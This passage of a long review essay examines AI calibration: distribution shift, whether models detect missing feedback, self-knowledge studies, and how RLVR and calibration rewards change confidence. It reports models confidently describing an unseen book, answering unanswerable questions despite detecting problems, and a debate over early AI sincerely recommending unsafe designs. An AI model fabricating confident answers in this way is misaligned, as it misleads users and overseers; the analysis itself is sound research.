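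They also put typos into the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With typos in 5% of the words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. GPT-5-thinking-nano fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, although most of its written reasoning suggested that it had detected the typos. Web text contains plenty of typos, so Llama had almost certainly seen many in training, and the altered questions were unfamiliar only to a degree. These results also measure only accuracy, which can fall without any loss of calibration.

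### Novelty and miscalibration

Even a perfect OOD detector would report only that an input is new. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out that a model can classify unfamiliar inputs correctly and familiar ones incorrectly. The same is true of calibration, as in this example with 1,000 questions:

| Questions | Number | Confidence | Right | Share right | Perfect detector |
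|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 70% | 70 | 70% | Flags all |
| Familiar | 900 | 90% | 720 | 80% | Flags none |

The detector flags every question on which the model is calibrated and none on which it is overconfident. Novelty is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for miscalibration. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's hidden regimes were groups of ordinary test questions. Concept shift doesn't change the inputs, so even a perfect detector would not have flagged the patchy chest X-rays that became a possible sign of COVID-19.

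## Whether a model can tell that its judgement was never checked

An out-of-distribution detector wouldn't flag the applicants the personnel manager rejected. What the manager lacks is a warning that no outcome ever came back for applicants like these. For an AI model, the equivalent would be confidence that drops wherever its feedback ran out. There is a short argument that confidence alone can't provide this warning:

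1. A model computes its confidence from the question and from what training left in the model.
2. Two worlds can agree on every answer that anyone checked, and on every question that nobody graded, yet differ in the right answers to the ungraded questions. The model gives the same confidence in both worlds, so it is miscalibrated in at least one.
3. A question doesn't show whether anyone ever graded answers to questions of its kind.

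If all three premises are true, a model's confidence alone can't show which questions were ungraded. The model may still be well calibrated on those questions, and it may have another way to identify them.

### Two worlds with identical data

The premise about two worlds is the most mathematical. Suppose every input is either a or b and belongs to class 1 or class 0. In the training data, the classes are equally common, and a makes up 80% of class 1 and 20% of class 0. A model with enough training data therefore learns that an a has an 80% chance of being in class 1 and a b has a 20% chance.

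After the model goes into use, the share of a's rises from 50% to 68%, and nobody labels the new inputs. One explanation is covariate shift, in which a's have become more common but each input means what it did before. Another is label shift, in which class 1 has become more common. If s is the new share of class 1, then

0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.68, so s = 0.8

In that case, b's from class 1 make up 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of all inputs, and b's from class 0 make up 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%, so a b is now equally likely to belong to either class.

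| Input | Share of new inputs | Model's forecast of class 1 | True rate under covariate shift | True rate under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 68% | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| b | 32% | 20% | 20% | 50% |

The labelled training data and the unlabelled new inputs are the same in both worlds, so collecting more unlabelled inputs would measure the 68% more precisely but wouldn't show which world is the real one. The model's forecasts are perfectly calibrated under covariate shift and have an ECE of about 0.19 under label shift. The safest forecast for b is 35%, which is off by 15 points either way.

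Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues prove the general result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). Their Proposition 1 assumes that someone knows the training distribution completely and also knows the distribution of new inputs. That person can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new inputs if and only if the available information and assumptions leave just one candidate for P(y | x), the probability of each label given the input.

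One direction is immediate, because a known P(y | x) determines how often any classifier is right. For the other direction, suppose the data leave two candidates for P(y | x). Take a classifier that answers 0 wherever the first candidate makes class 1 more likely than the second does, and 1 wherever it makes class 1 less likely. This classifier makes more errors if the first candidate is true, and the data don't show which one is. For calibration, if b has a 20% chance of class 1 in one world and a 50% chance in the other, no single forecast for b can match both.

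Garg and colleagues illustrate the proposition with the same two kinds of shift, using bell curves instead of a's and b's. They state that the two assumptions imply different error rates for every classifier. That claim is too strong, because one term in their derivation has the wrong sign. In the a/b example, a classifier that answers class 1 for a and class 0 for b is right 80% of the time under both kinds of shift. The proposition still holds because it requires only one classifier whose accuracy differs, such as one that always answers class 1. That classifier is right 61% of the time under covariate shift and 80% under label shift.

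*Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) contains a similar theorem about prediction sets, the sets of possible answers that conformal prediction produces. Without labelled data from the target, or assumptions that connect the target to something observable, a method can guarantee the chosen success rate only by giving sets that are almost useless in the worst case. In the proof, every possible answer is equally likely to be right, so if there are ten, a set must include nine to have a 90% chance of containing the right one.

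### Assumptions that rule worlds out

These are worst-case results, and people often know enough to rule out the worst case. For example, a physician who expects label shift during an outbreak can rule out one of the two worlds and correct the forecasts without any new diagnoses.

Assumptions can even make up for selective feedback. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) considers a model whose developers have outcomes for only some of the original cases and none for the target. If the paper's assumptions hold, including covariate shift, the developers can calculate the model's expected error on the target. But the personnel manager couldn't tell from the files whether such an assumption holds below the cut-off.

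*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) therefore recommends that anyone deploying a model first state how they think the data have shifted. If they can verify that the shift is of a particular kind, a method that needs no new labels may be justified. If the shift could be anything, they need some labelled examples from the target distribution, because unlabelled inputs show only how the inputs changed.

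In the a/b example, 20 graded b's would usually be enough to tell covariate shift from label shift. About 4 of them would belong to class 1 under covariate shift, and about 10 under label shift. Someone who chose label shift whenever at least 7 belonged to class 1 would be wrong about 9% of the time under covariate shift and 6% of the time under label shift. But the research director would need years to collect 20 graded ten-year strategies.

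No standard assumption covers the move from testing code to judging research strategies, so many worlds remain possible, though some are more plausible than others. A forecaster who thought covariate shift twice as likely as label shift could reasonably give b a 30% chance of class 1, the weighted average of 20% under covariate shift and 50% under label shift. Like the historian's 70%, that forecast would be miscalibrated in both worlds. Dawid's theorem doesn't apply here because it covers forecasters who learn the outcomes.

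### What the model can see besides the question

The premise that confidence comes from the question and from training is true only if "the question" includes everything the model receives. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. If the study exists, the model should report its conclusion, and if it doesn't, the model should decline to answer. A model that sees only the question behaves the same way in both cases, so if it has a better than even chance of responding correctly in one, it has a worse than even chance in the other.

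A search engine would let the model tell these worlds apart, but Mason and Anand argue that training may not teach it to use the search results honestly. If checking an answer takes more resources than the grader has, the grader gives a true answer and a plausible invention the same reward. They conclude that no learning algorithm could learn from these rewards to answer in one case and abstain in the other.

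This conclusion is too strong for training as a whole. A model trained on easily checked citations might learn to abstain when a search doesn't find the cited paper, and then do the same with citations that nobody checked. The theorem shows that a model can't learn this habit from unchecked answers alone, but whether the habit carries over from checked answers is an empirical question. Mason and Anand also limit their result to supervision after deployment, since people who prepare training data can spend much longer on each example.

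A model can also report its own record if it is given that record. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on multiple-choice questions from 20 subjects. Simulated users commented on the answers, but the comments were sometimes wrong and sometimes missing. Each model then estimated its accuracy in each subject. When given the correct statistics, every model repeated them exactly.

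Learning from the raw history was much harder. GPT-5.5 answered 93% of the questions correctly. With the history of questions and comments, its estimates for individual subjects were off by about 16 points on average, compared with 14 points without it.

Missing verdicts caused more error than wrong ones. Simply counting the users' verdicts gave estimates that were off by 15 points on average across the models. Correcting every wrong verdict reduced the error to 11 points, and the rest came from answers with no verdict. A record of feedback can show which answers have no verdict, but the model still has to estimate what the missing verdicts would have been.

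### What a model can learn from text

The weakest of the three premises is that a question doesn't reveal whether anyone graded answers to similar questions, because some questions reveal a lot. If a question describes a strategy that will run for ten years, a reader can tell that the outcome is ten years away. Language models also learn from text in which economists dispute the effects of old reforms, scientists report failed replications, and philosophers disagree about what would settle a question. A model could infer from such text that feedback on long-range policy is scarce.

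The 2026 position paper *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* argues that a language model learns from text how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they express it. That is partly true, but text also records many predictions along with what happened later. In principle, a model could learn from these records that confident forecasts of wars or share prices often fail.

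A model may have this knowledge without using it to set its confidence. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports that in ten open models, stated confidence was essentially uncorrelated with accuracy until the researchers trained the models on graded answers. The models presumably already had general knowledge about hard subjects, but it had little effect on their stated confidence.

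A model that can identify which fields lack feedback may still be unable to tell which of its own answers received it. Most text describes feedback that people get. Much of a model's training also takes place after it has learned from web text, so that text may not show whether a developer graded, for example, the model's answers about contract law. Descriptions of earlier models can support a guess that developers grade code and mathematics automatically, but that guess applies equally to any similar model.

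### Whether self-knowledge is about the model itself

Recent experiments suggest that language models' self-assessments consist largely of such general knowledge. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer various questions, then compared pairs of models. If models know their own abilities, a model that says it can answer a question should do better on it than one that says it can't. Moran and Whiting found almost no such relationship after accounting for differences in the models' overall accuracy.

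The models largely matched in which factual questions they rated as hard, and differed mainly in how readily they predicted they could answer. The apparent exception was mathematics, where the reasoning models were trying to solve the problem before predicting whether they could. Moran and Whiting conclude that models have some information about what language models can do in general, but little about their own particular limits.

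Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models could predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, one of which measured accuracy in different subjects. After models saw the exact test questions, their predictions of which subjects they would do well in had an average correlation of 0.43 with their actual results. Their predictions for "capable AI agents in general" had a correlation of 0.40 with those results, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.62.

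This is weaker evidence than it looks, because models mostly find the same subjects hard. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the measurable variation in accuracy was specific to a model, so a model had very little to know about its own accuracy that didn't also apply to other models. But the same pattern appeared across all nine evaluations, including some in which models behaved very differently. The correlation averaged 0.24 for questions about the model itself and 0.28 for questions about AI agents in general.

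Training can also change a model's behaviour without enabling the model to describe the change. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) trained models to avoid certain ingredients. Compliance rose from 4% to about 90%, but the models became worse at listing what they were supposed to avoid.

No model in these experiments was asked which kinds of answer had been graded during its training, so the evidence is indirect. It suggests that a model could identify a field where AI systems in general get little feedback, but gives much less reason to expect that a model could identify a gap specific to its own training, such as a branch of law that its developers happened to leave out.

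### Do models lower their confidence where feedback is missing?

Models recognise some questions that nobody can answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that called for an admission of uncertainty. Most models did well on questions whose answers are generally recognised as unknown, and were almost perfect on one set of these. They did much worse when a question left out a necessary detail or rested on a false assumption. For example, a model asked how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram should ask what the dog weighs.

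Training models to reason at length reduced the share of such questions on which they abstained by an average of 24%. These models often gave a definite answer even when their written reasoning expressed doubt. All the models in the study are now old, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current ones.

Mason and Anand found a similar contrast in four families of open models. The models were less sure about things they obviously couldn't know, such as what was in the next room, and most confident about plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name. Overall, a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one only about 28% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance.

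In both studies, models were more cautious when a question's wording suggested that it couldn't be answered. A question about the meaning of life or next month's weather resembles many that people have described as unanswerable, but a question about an invented syndrome looks like any other medical question, just as a ten-year share forecast looked ordinary to Kahneman and Klein's analyst.

Disbelief may also lower a model's confidence ratings in a field where nobody can check the answers. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), six models rated their confidence in religious and scientific beliefs. Answering as themselves, they gave average ratings of 2.1 to 3.4 for religious beliefs and 5.5 to 6.1 for scientific ones. People in the same study gave 5.4 for religious beliefs and 5.9 for scientific ones. The models' low ratings for religious beliefs could reflect caution about claims that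 nobody can test, but they could equally mean that the models thought the beliefs were false. These ratings also depended heavily on the role the models took, rising to between 5.1 and 5.5 when they answered on behalf of human participants.

Ease of checking doesn't reliably predict where a model's confidence is most informative, either. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) compared 33 models on a general-knowledge test. The models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones best in applied professional subjects and worst in formal reasoning and natural science, even though formal reasoning is among the easiest fields to check. But every question had an answer key, so this result can't show what happens where no key exists.

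The direction of the error varies too. In LADDER, 14 of the 18 models, without seeing any history, estimated their accuracy by subject better than a flat guess of 50% would have. A model that is usually right should beat that guess easily, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not. It answered 93% of the questions correctly but underestimated its accuracy by an average of 68 points.

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) report another case of apparent underconfidence in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* They showed models results from related experiments and asked for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true, for example that a drug reduces a gene's activity in a certain type of cancer cell. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752. But their probabilities were too low on average, and their Brier scores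 were no better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%.

Igoe and colleagues call this underconfidence, but a model that gives a hypothesis a 20% chance is 80% confident that it is not supported. The models may also have given low numbers because they sensibly assumed a different distribution from the one in the test. The researchers had balanced the test so that half of the hypotheses were true, while the original data were imbalanced. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration modestly but made their rankings worse. The study is therefore good evidence against assuming that models always favour the hypothesis in front of them, but it doesn't show that they are cautious in unfamiliar science.

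Detecting that feedback is missing also isn't enough to determine how large a correction to make. A model that lowers its confidence on all policy questions because feedback on them is rare may become underconfident. A person acting on its advice may prefer that to overconfidence, depending on the consequences of each kind of error.

Even if a model can judge its own reliability accurately, that may not change what it does. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested 16 models and found that they could identify their weak subjects better than chance, but often failed to use this information when deciding how to act. Controlling that decision from outside the model reduced the rate of confident failures from 60% to 14%.

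### The Doctor Fry test

One informal test shows how a model can fail to notice that it lacks information. The tester found a second-hand copy of *Doctor Fry*, Derek Winterbottom's 1977 biography of an English headmaster. The publisher had printed only 2,000 copies, and the tester could find no digital version. The tester asked GPT-5.6 Sol what it thought of Winterbottom's description of Fry's cricketing abilities.

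The model found some facts about Fry online and judged Winterbottom's description slightly generous, which it attributed to the biographer's admiration for Fry. According to the tester, almost none of this matched the book. The model didn't mention at any reasoning setting that it hadn't seen the text. When the tester repeated the question and asked for epistemic humility, the model admitted this at one low setting. Its other answers mostly became more tentative in tone.

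The model may have failed because it didn't register that it lacked the book, or it may have registered this and answered anyway because training had rewarded helpful-sounding answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) makes the second explanation more plausible. It finds that reasoning models often answer unanswerable questions even though they can detect that something is wrong with the questions. If that happened here, better detection wouldn't have helped, and the developers would need to change how the model responds to what it detects.

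The test involved one book and one main question, so it can't show how common the problem is. It also concerned missing information, which is easier to notice than missing feedback. The model could have searched for the book and failed to find it, but a model couldn't learn from that kind of search that nobody had ever graded its judgements of literary biographies.

### Would a capable agent correct itself?

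People who work on AI safety disagree about whether such failures would persist in more capable systems. In a 2026 exchange, one side argued that early transformative AI, meaning the first systems able to change society on a very large scale, may be overconfident about its own work. It might sincerely recommend an unsafe design for a still more powerful AI because the design seemed safe. Inspecting the system for deception might reveal nothing, because it would not have detected its own error.

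The main objection was that a system capable enough to be dangerous would notice its overconfidence after a few mistakes and correct it. The correction seems very easy, since the system only has to lower the confidence it would otherwise have given. Overconfidence should also hinder research by drawing effort into projects that fail, so a system that had succeeded at many difficult tasks would be unlikely to have kept such a simple bias.

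This is a strong objection to the idea of an AI that is overconfident about everything. The critic granted that poor predictions were more plausible on subjects with little data, but still found it odd to expect that failure in a good researcher, because research requires generalising from limited data.

Another participant described how an agent could calibrate itself on almost any well-defined class of questions. To predict blood-test results for patients with chest pain, for example, it could collect past cases, test its own predictions against them and fit a correction. The participant said this could fail if the true answers were much harder for the agent to obtain than for humans, if humans noticed a subgroup of cases that the agent had overlooked, or if the agent had never calibrated itself on a subject because it seemed unimportant until the world changed.

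The proposed remedy starts with collecting outcomes, so it can't be used where there are none. An agent could apply a correction learned on code to its judgements of research strategy. But as with temperature scaling, this helps only if its errors in the two subjects are similar, and an agent can't tell whether they are from its record on code alone.

Both sides' arguments allow for some feedback. An AI that designs safety measures can run small experiments, and other researchers can find flaws in its arguments. These checks could expose many mistakes and make the AI more careful in general. They would be least informative about problems that appear only in a much more powerful system, since nobody could observe those problems until someone had built it.

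The participants also disagreed about how quickly an AI would learn from the mistakes it did see. The critic was imagining systems that keep learning while they work, which current language models mostly don't do. One reply was that the first dangerous systems might need many more examples than a person to learn the same lesson. Another was that developers might not correct overconfidence even if it were easy to do, because they have other priorities.

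Overconfidence could also limit the damage by making an AI's plans fail early, while people can still respond. This protection is strongest for plans that fail quickly and visibly. A ten-year research strategy can be wrong from the start and show no sign of it for years, either to people or to the AI that proposed it.

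## How training on checkable tasks changes a language model's confidence, and how far calibration transfers

Mathematical errors can be found much sooner than flaws in a ten-year strategy. Developers use this quick feedback to train reasoning models through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Despite this plentiful feedback, the resulting models are often not well calibrated, because the reward depends only on the answer and not on the model's confidence in it.

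### Why a reward for correctness gives no reason to report doubt

A common RLVR algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), judges each attempt against the others at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes every token in the right attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. A right attempt has the same advantage whether the model worked out the answer or guessed it.

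*Prospective Hindsight* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also asks the model, before each attempt is checked, whether it expects the attempt to succeed, and uses the answer to help classify the attempt.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model expected success | Confident success | Overconfident failure |
| Model expected failure | Underconfident success | Aware failure |

A correctness reward depends on whether the model succeeded, regardless of whether it expected to. Zhang and colleagues doubled the weight of attempts where expectation and result disagreed. On science questions, the share of expected successes that turned out wrong fell from 73% early in training to 24% at the end. With their starting method it fell from 75% to 34%, so overconfident failures became much rarer even without the extra weight, as the model improved. Giving extra weight only to the failures brought the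 share down to 25%, which suggests that they accounted for most of the added benefit.

Rewarding only correct answers also discourages a model from admitting ignorance. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and any other response earns 0. A model with a 10% chance of guessing right then earns 0.1 on average by guessing and nothing by saying that it doesn't know. If it also states its confidence, its reward is the same whether it says 10% or 99%.

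This explains why doubt goes unrewarded, but not why confidence should rise. Part of the reason is the effect on output probabilities. Suppose a question about a chance event has the answer A in 70% of training examples and B in the other 30%. If the model answers A with probability π, its expected reward is

0.7π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.3 + 0.4π

which is highest at π = 1. The model should always answer A, so its output probability becomes 100% for an answer that is right 70% of the time. A model that learns to imitate the examples instead maximises 0.7 ln π + 0.3 ln(1 − π), which is highest at π = 0.7.

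This difference fits the results of *Know When You're Wrong* (2026). Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, cut the calibration error of the small model Qwen3-4B from 0.163 to 0.034. GRPO and a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers both made the model's confidence less reliable. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, also found that models trained only to predict the next token can be well calibrated about the meaning of their answers when confidence is estimated from repeated samples.

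Most mathematics problems have one right answer, so chance events can't be the whole explanation. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that RLVR drives a model to put all its probability on a single correct response. Their proposition is that every optimal solution does this, which is too strong, since any mixture of correct responses earns the full reward. Concentrating on one correct response is still optimal, though, so the reward doesn't discourage it. Full confidence is calibrated on a training problem that the model always gets right. But on a slightly different problem, the model may concentrate its probability just as much on a wrong answer.

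### How confidence changed in Qwen3-8B

Ma and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems using GRPO and tracked its confidence on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American school students. Average confidence, taken from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Positive calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. This version of ECE counts only groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy.

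Their fuller results are more mixed. These are averages over five mathematics tests, and the same pair of overconfidence figures appears among them:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| Token probabilities: ECE | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| Token probabilities: positive calibration error | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| Token probabilities: AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence: ECE | 0.435 | 0.372 |
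| Stated confidence: positive calibration error | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| Stated confidence: AUROC | 0.609 | 0.532 |

The accuracy figures are from the runs that used token probabilities. Overall calibration error (ECE) fell for both measures of confidence because accuracy rose. Overconfidence increased for token probabilities but decreased for stated confidence. By the paper's formula, positive calibration error, which measures overconfidence, can't exceed ECE because it adds up only some of the same gaps. But after training it is 0.362, while ECE is 0.248. Ma and colleagues probably averaged over only the overconfident groups. If so, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew in those groups while shrinking overall.

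Training most clearly damaged the model's stated confidence, which afterward was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Ma and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) distorts the model's internal representations, because a separate classifier trained to predict the model's mistakes did poorly, with an AUROC of 0.642 on the AIME, where 0.5 is chance. Yet the model's own token probabilities reached 0.736 on the same contest, so they still carried information about which answers were right.

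Fan and colleagues found more evidence of this in mathematics and coding. They replaced a GRPO-trained model's stated confidence with an average over the digits it might have written. Without further training, the AUROC rose from 0.775 to 0.864 on mathematics and from 0.753 to 0.833 on code.

### After correctness training, new subjects are worse

Accuracy gains on the subject a model trained on can make its rising confidence there hard to notice, but those gains don't always carry over to other subjects. The evidence includes *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) and *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026). The table shows stated confidence before and after training that rewarded only correctness.

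| Study and training subject | Accuracy, same subject | ECE, same subject | Accuracy, other subjects | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, questions about documents | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 47.8% → 52.5% | 0.45 → 0.49 |
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | 59.3% → 64.2% | 0.34 → 0.32 | 45.4% → 43.9% | 0.47 → 0.52 |
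| Finlay and colleagues, mathematics, smaller model | 76.1% → 78.9% | 0.21 → 0.21 | 34.6% → 36.0% | 0.47 → 0.57 |
| Finlay and colleagues, mathematics, larger model | 75.1% → 83.3% | 0.14 → 0.16 | 36.7% → 40.8% | 0.48 → 0.59 |

Calibration error on other subjects rose in every row. In the last row it rose by 11 points although accuracy improved by 4 points, so the model must have become much more confident in its answers. An evaluator who tested these models only on their training subject would have seen little change in calibration, or an improvement.

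Fan and colleagues, by contrast, found that training in one domain improved calibration in another. After GRPO training on mathematics, ECE on code fell from 0.418 to 0.315, and after training on code, ECE on mathematics fell from 0.472 to 0.335. Mathematics and programming may share enough skills for training on one to help with the other, and accuracy also rose in both cases. But accuracy on code rose by only 4 points while ECE fell by 10, so higher accuracy alone doesn't explain the improvement.

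Commercial reasoning models are another reason not to treat growing overconfidence as inevitable. Michael and colleagues tested models on LifeEval and found that overconfidence increased much less with difficulty in reasoning models than in chat models. Developers combine RLVR with other training and may correct some of its effects.

### A reward that depends on confidence

Damani and colleagues add a Brier score to the reward. In their method, called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of its uncertainty and then states a confidence q. The reward is

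reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong one earns −0.81. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the best report is therefore q = p, which earns p². Since p² increases with p, the answer that earns the most is also the one most likely to be right. The table compares this reward with its two parts.

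| What the model does | Chance of being right | Stated confidence | Correctness alone | Brier term alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives its best answer honestly | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| Gives its best answer overconfidently | 60% | 100% | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Gives a weaker answer honestly | 30% | 30% | 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gives a deliberately wrong answer | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

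The correctness reward for the best answer is the same whether the model reports its confidence honestly or overstates it. The Brier term alone is highest for a deliberate error, because the model can be certain that the answer is wrong. Only the combined reward is highest when the model gives the best answer and reports its confidence honestly.

Not every proper scoring rule works here. A logarithmic score adds ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. With an honest confidence of 60%, the expected total is

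0.6 + 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 = −0.07

which is less than the 0 for a deliberate error. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded score avoids this problem if the correctness reward has enough weight.

One test of RLCR used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. One or both of the necessary paragraphs were removed from two thirds of the examples, so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. RLCR had an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for correctness training, and nearly the same accuracy (62.1% against 63.0%).

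The proof describes the best possible model, but training usually starts with an overconfident one. A model that always reports 100% confidence and is right 30% of the time scores an average of −0.40. Until it learns to report less confidence, it would score higher by giving deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence. Ma and colleagues point out that right answers tend to be the more confident ones, so making them more likely also raises average confidence, which is already too high. They prove that the best steps for accuracy and for calibration therefore conflict in an overconfident model. However, their proof holds accuracy fixed when deriving the calibration step, so it leaves out how rising accuracy narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy.

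The evidence on whether RLCR lowers accuracy is mixed. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on the AIME was 32.8% with RLCR and 40.0% with correctness training, a difference of about two problems on a contest with only 30. Their own method, which rewards the reasoning and the confidence number separately, scored 41.6%. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, RLCR was slightly more accurate than correctness training on eight mathematics tests, 65.3% to 64.2%.

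### Can right-or-wrong labels teach calibration?

Nair and Sinaga (2025) argue in *Disproving the Feasibility of Learned Confidence Calibration Under Binary Supervision* that this kind of training can't work. They claim to prove that no algorithm can learn confidence that is both calibrated and varied from answers labeled only "right" or "wrong". Their main reason is that a right answer gets the same label whether the model should have been 60% or 90% sure, and that one label carries at most one bit of information.

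Both observations are true of a single answer, but a model learns calibration from many answers. Among questions where it should be 60% sure, 40% of its answers are wrong, and among those where it should be 90% sure, 10% are wrong. Weather forecasters also get binary labels, since each day it either rains or doesn't.

The error is easiest to see in their argument that confidence must collapse to one value. They calculate how training on the squared error changes the confidence in right answers, find that it always pushes toward 100%, and conclude that all right answers end up with the same confidence. But wrong answers push the other way. If the model is right with probability p, then up to a constant factor,

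upward push = p(1 − q)

downward push = (1 − p)q

With p = 0.6 and q = 0.9, the upward push is 0.06 and the downward push is 0.36, so confidence falls until q = 0.6, where both are 0.24. For questions with p = 0.9, the two pushes balance at q = 0.9. A model that can tell the two kinds of question apart can therefore learn both values. Nair and Sinaga state in Lemma 8 that the Brier score is lowest at the true probability, which contradicts their main claim.

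They also report experiments in which small networks failed to meet their standard for varied confidence, but a training method's failure doesn't prove that the standard is impossible to meet. Fan and colleagues provide a counterexample. They read confidence from the relative probabilities of two reserved tokens and train it directly on the squared error, using targets built only from right-or-wrong labels. On code, the method had an ECE of about 0.05 and gave users 932 different cut-offs for deciding which answers to trust. The models that wrote their confidence as a number gave between 10 and 17 cut-offs.

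Nair and Sinaga are right that such labels are noisy, and that scoring correctness alone rewards guessing. But their argument misses a practical obstacle. Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence levels a model gives, and untrained models rarely give low ones. Wang and colleagues found that three open models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers to mathematics problems. They also prove that training's push toward or away from a confidence level is at most proportional to how often the model gives it. If a model gives 95% almost every time, training can therefore only weakly reinforce 60%, even when 60% would earn more reward.

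RLCR reduced average calibration error in experiments, but training didn't improve discrimination, the model's ability to give correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones. The model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on one test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. It had shifted among a few confidence values it often gave, without learning much about which questions were hard.

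Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. For each problem, they sample 50 answers and build a target from the overall success rate and the result of the individual answer:

target = 0.5 × success rate + 0.5 × correct

If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the target is 0.8 for the right ones and 0.3 for the wrong ones. The average target is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, the same as the success rate. Wang and colleagues prove that the true chance of success is therefore still the best single confidence for the problem. They then select training examples so that each target value appears equally often and the model practices with the whole range.

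### How researchers test transfer

Two papers from 2022 were early tests of whether a language model's calibration carries over to new questions. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on arithmetic problems, and it remained moderately calibrated on other kinds of arithmetic. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they could answer a question. The predictions carried over partly to new tasks but were less well calibrated there.

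Models now reason at length before answering, and researchers can train the reasoning and the confidence together. Tests also cover larger changes of subject, such as from mathematics to trivia. The basic finding has changed less, as new methods often make confidence on a new subject far better calibrated than it was before training, but usually still worse than on the training subject.

Finlay and colleagues' method, also called CALIBER, has the model state its confidence twice, before it reasons and after it answers. Training compares the first estimate with the share of the model's attempts at that problem that succeed, and the second with whether that particular answer is correct. Finlay's team trained two models on mathematics, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, and tested the second estimate on GPQA (graduate-level science questions), TriviaQA (general trivia) and SimpleQA (questions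 about obscure facts).

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, used supervised fine-tuning instead. They trained GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence on a mixture of academic questions, school mathematics and trivia, with targets based on how often its repeated answers agreed. They then tested it on questions about medicine, law and common misconceptions.

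| Training | Test | ECE on the training subject, after | ECE on the test, before → after | AUROC on the test, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALIBER (30B), mathematics | GPQA | 0.022 | 0.248 → 0.025 | 0.626 → 0.731 |
| CALIBER (30B), mathematics | TriviaQA | 0.022 | 0.298 → 0.111 | 0.597 → 0.857 |
| CALIBER (30B), mathematics | SimpleQA | 0.022 | 0.887 → 0.399 | 0.583 → 0.673 |
| RLCR, HotpotQA | Six other sets | 0.03 | 0.40 → 0.21 | 0.54 → 0.68 |
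| RLCR, mathematics | Five other sets | 0.10 | 0.45 → 0.25 | 0.53 → 0.60 |
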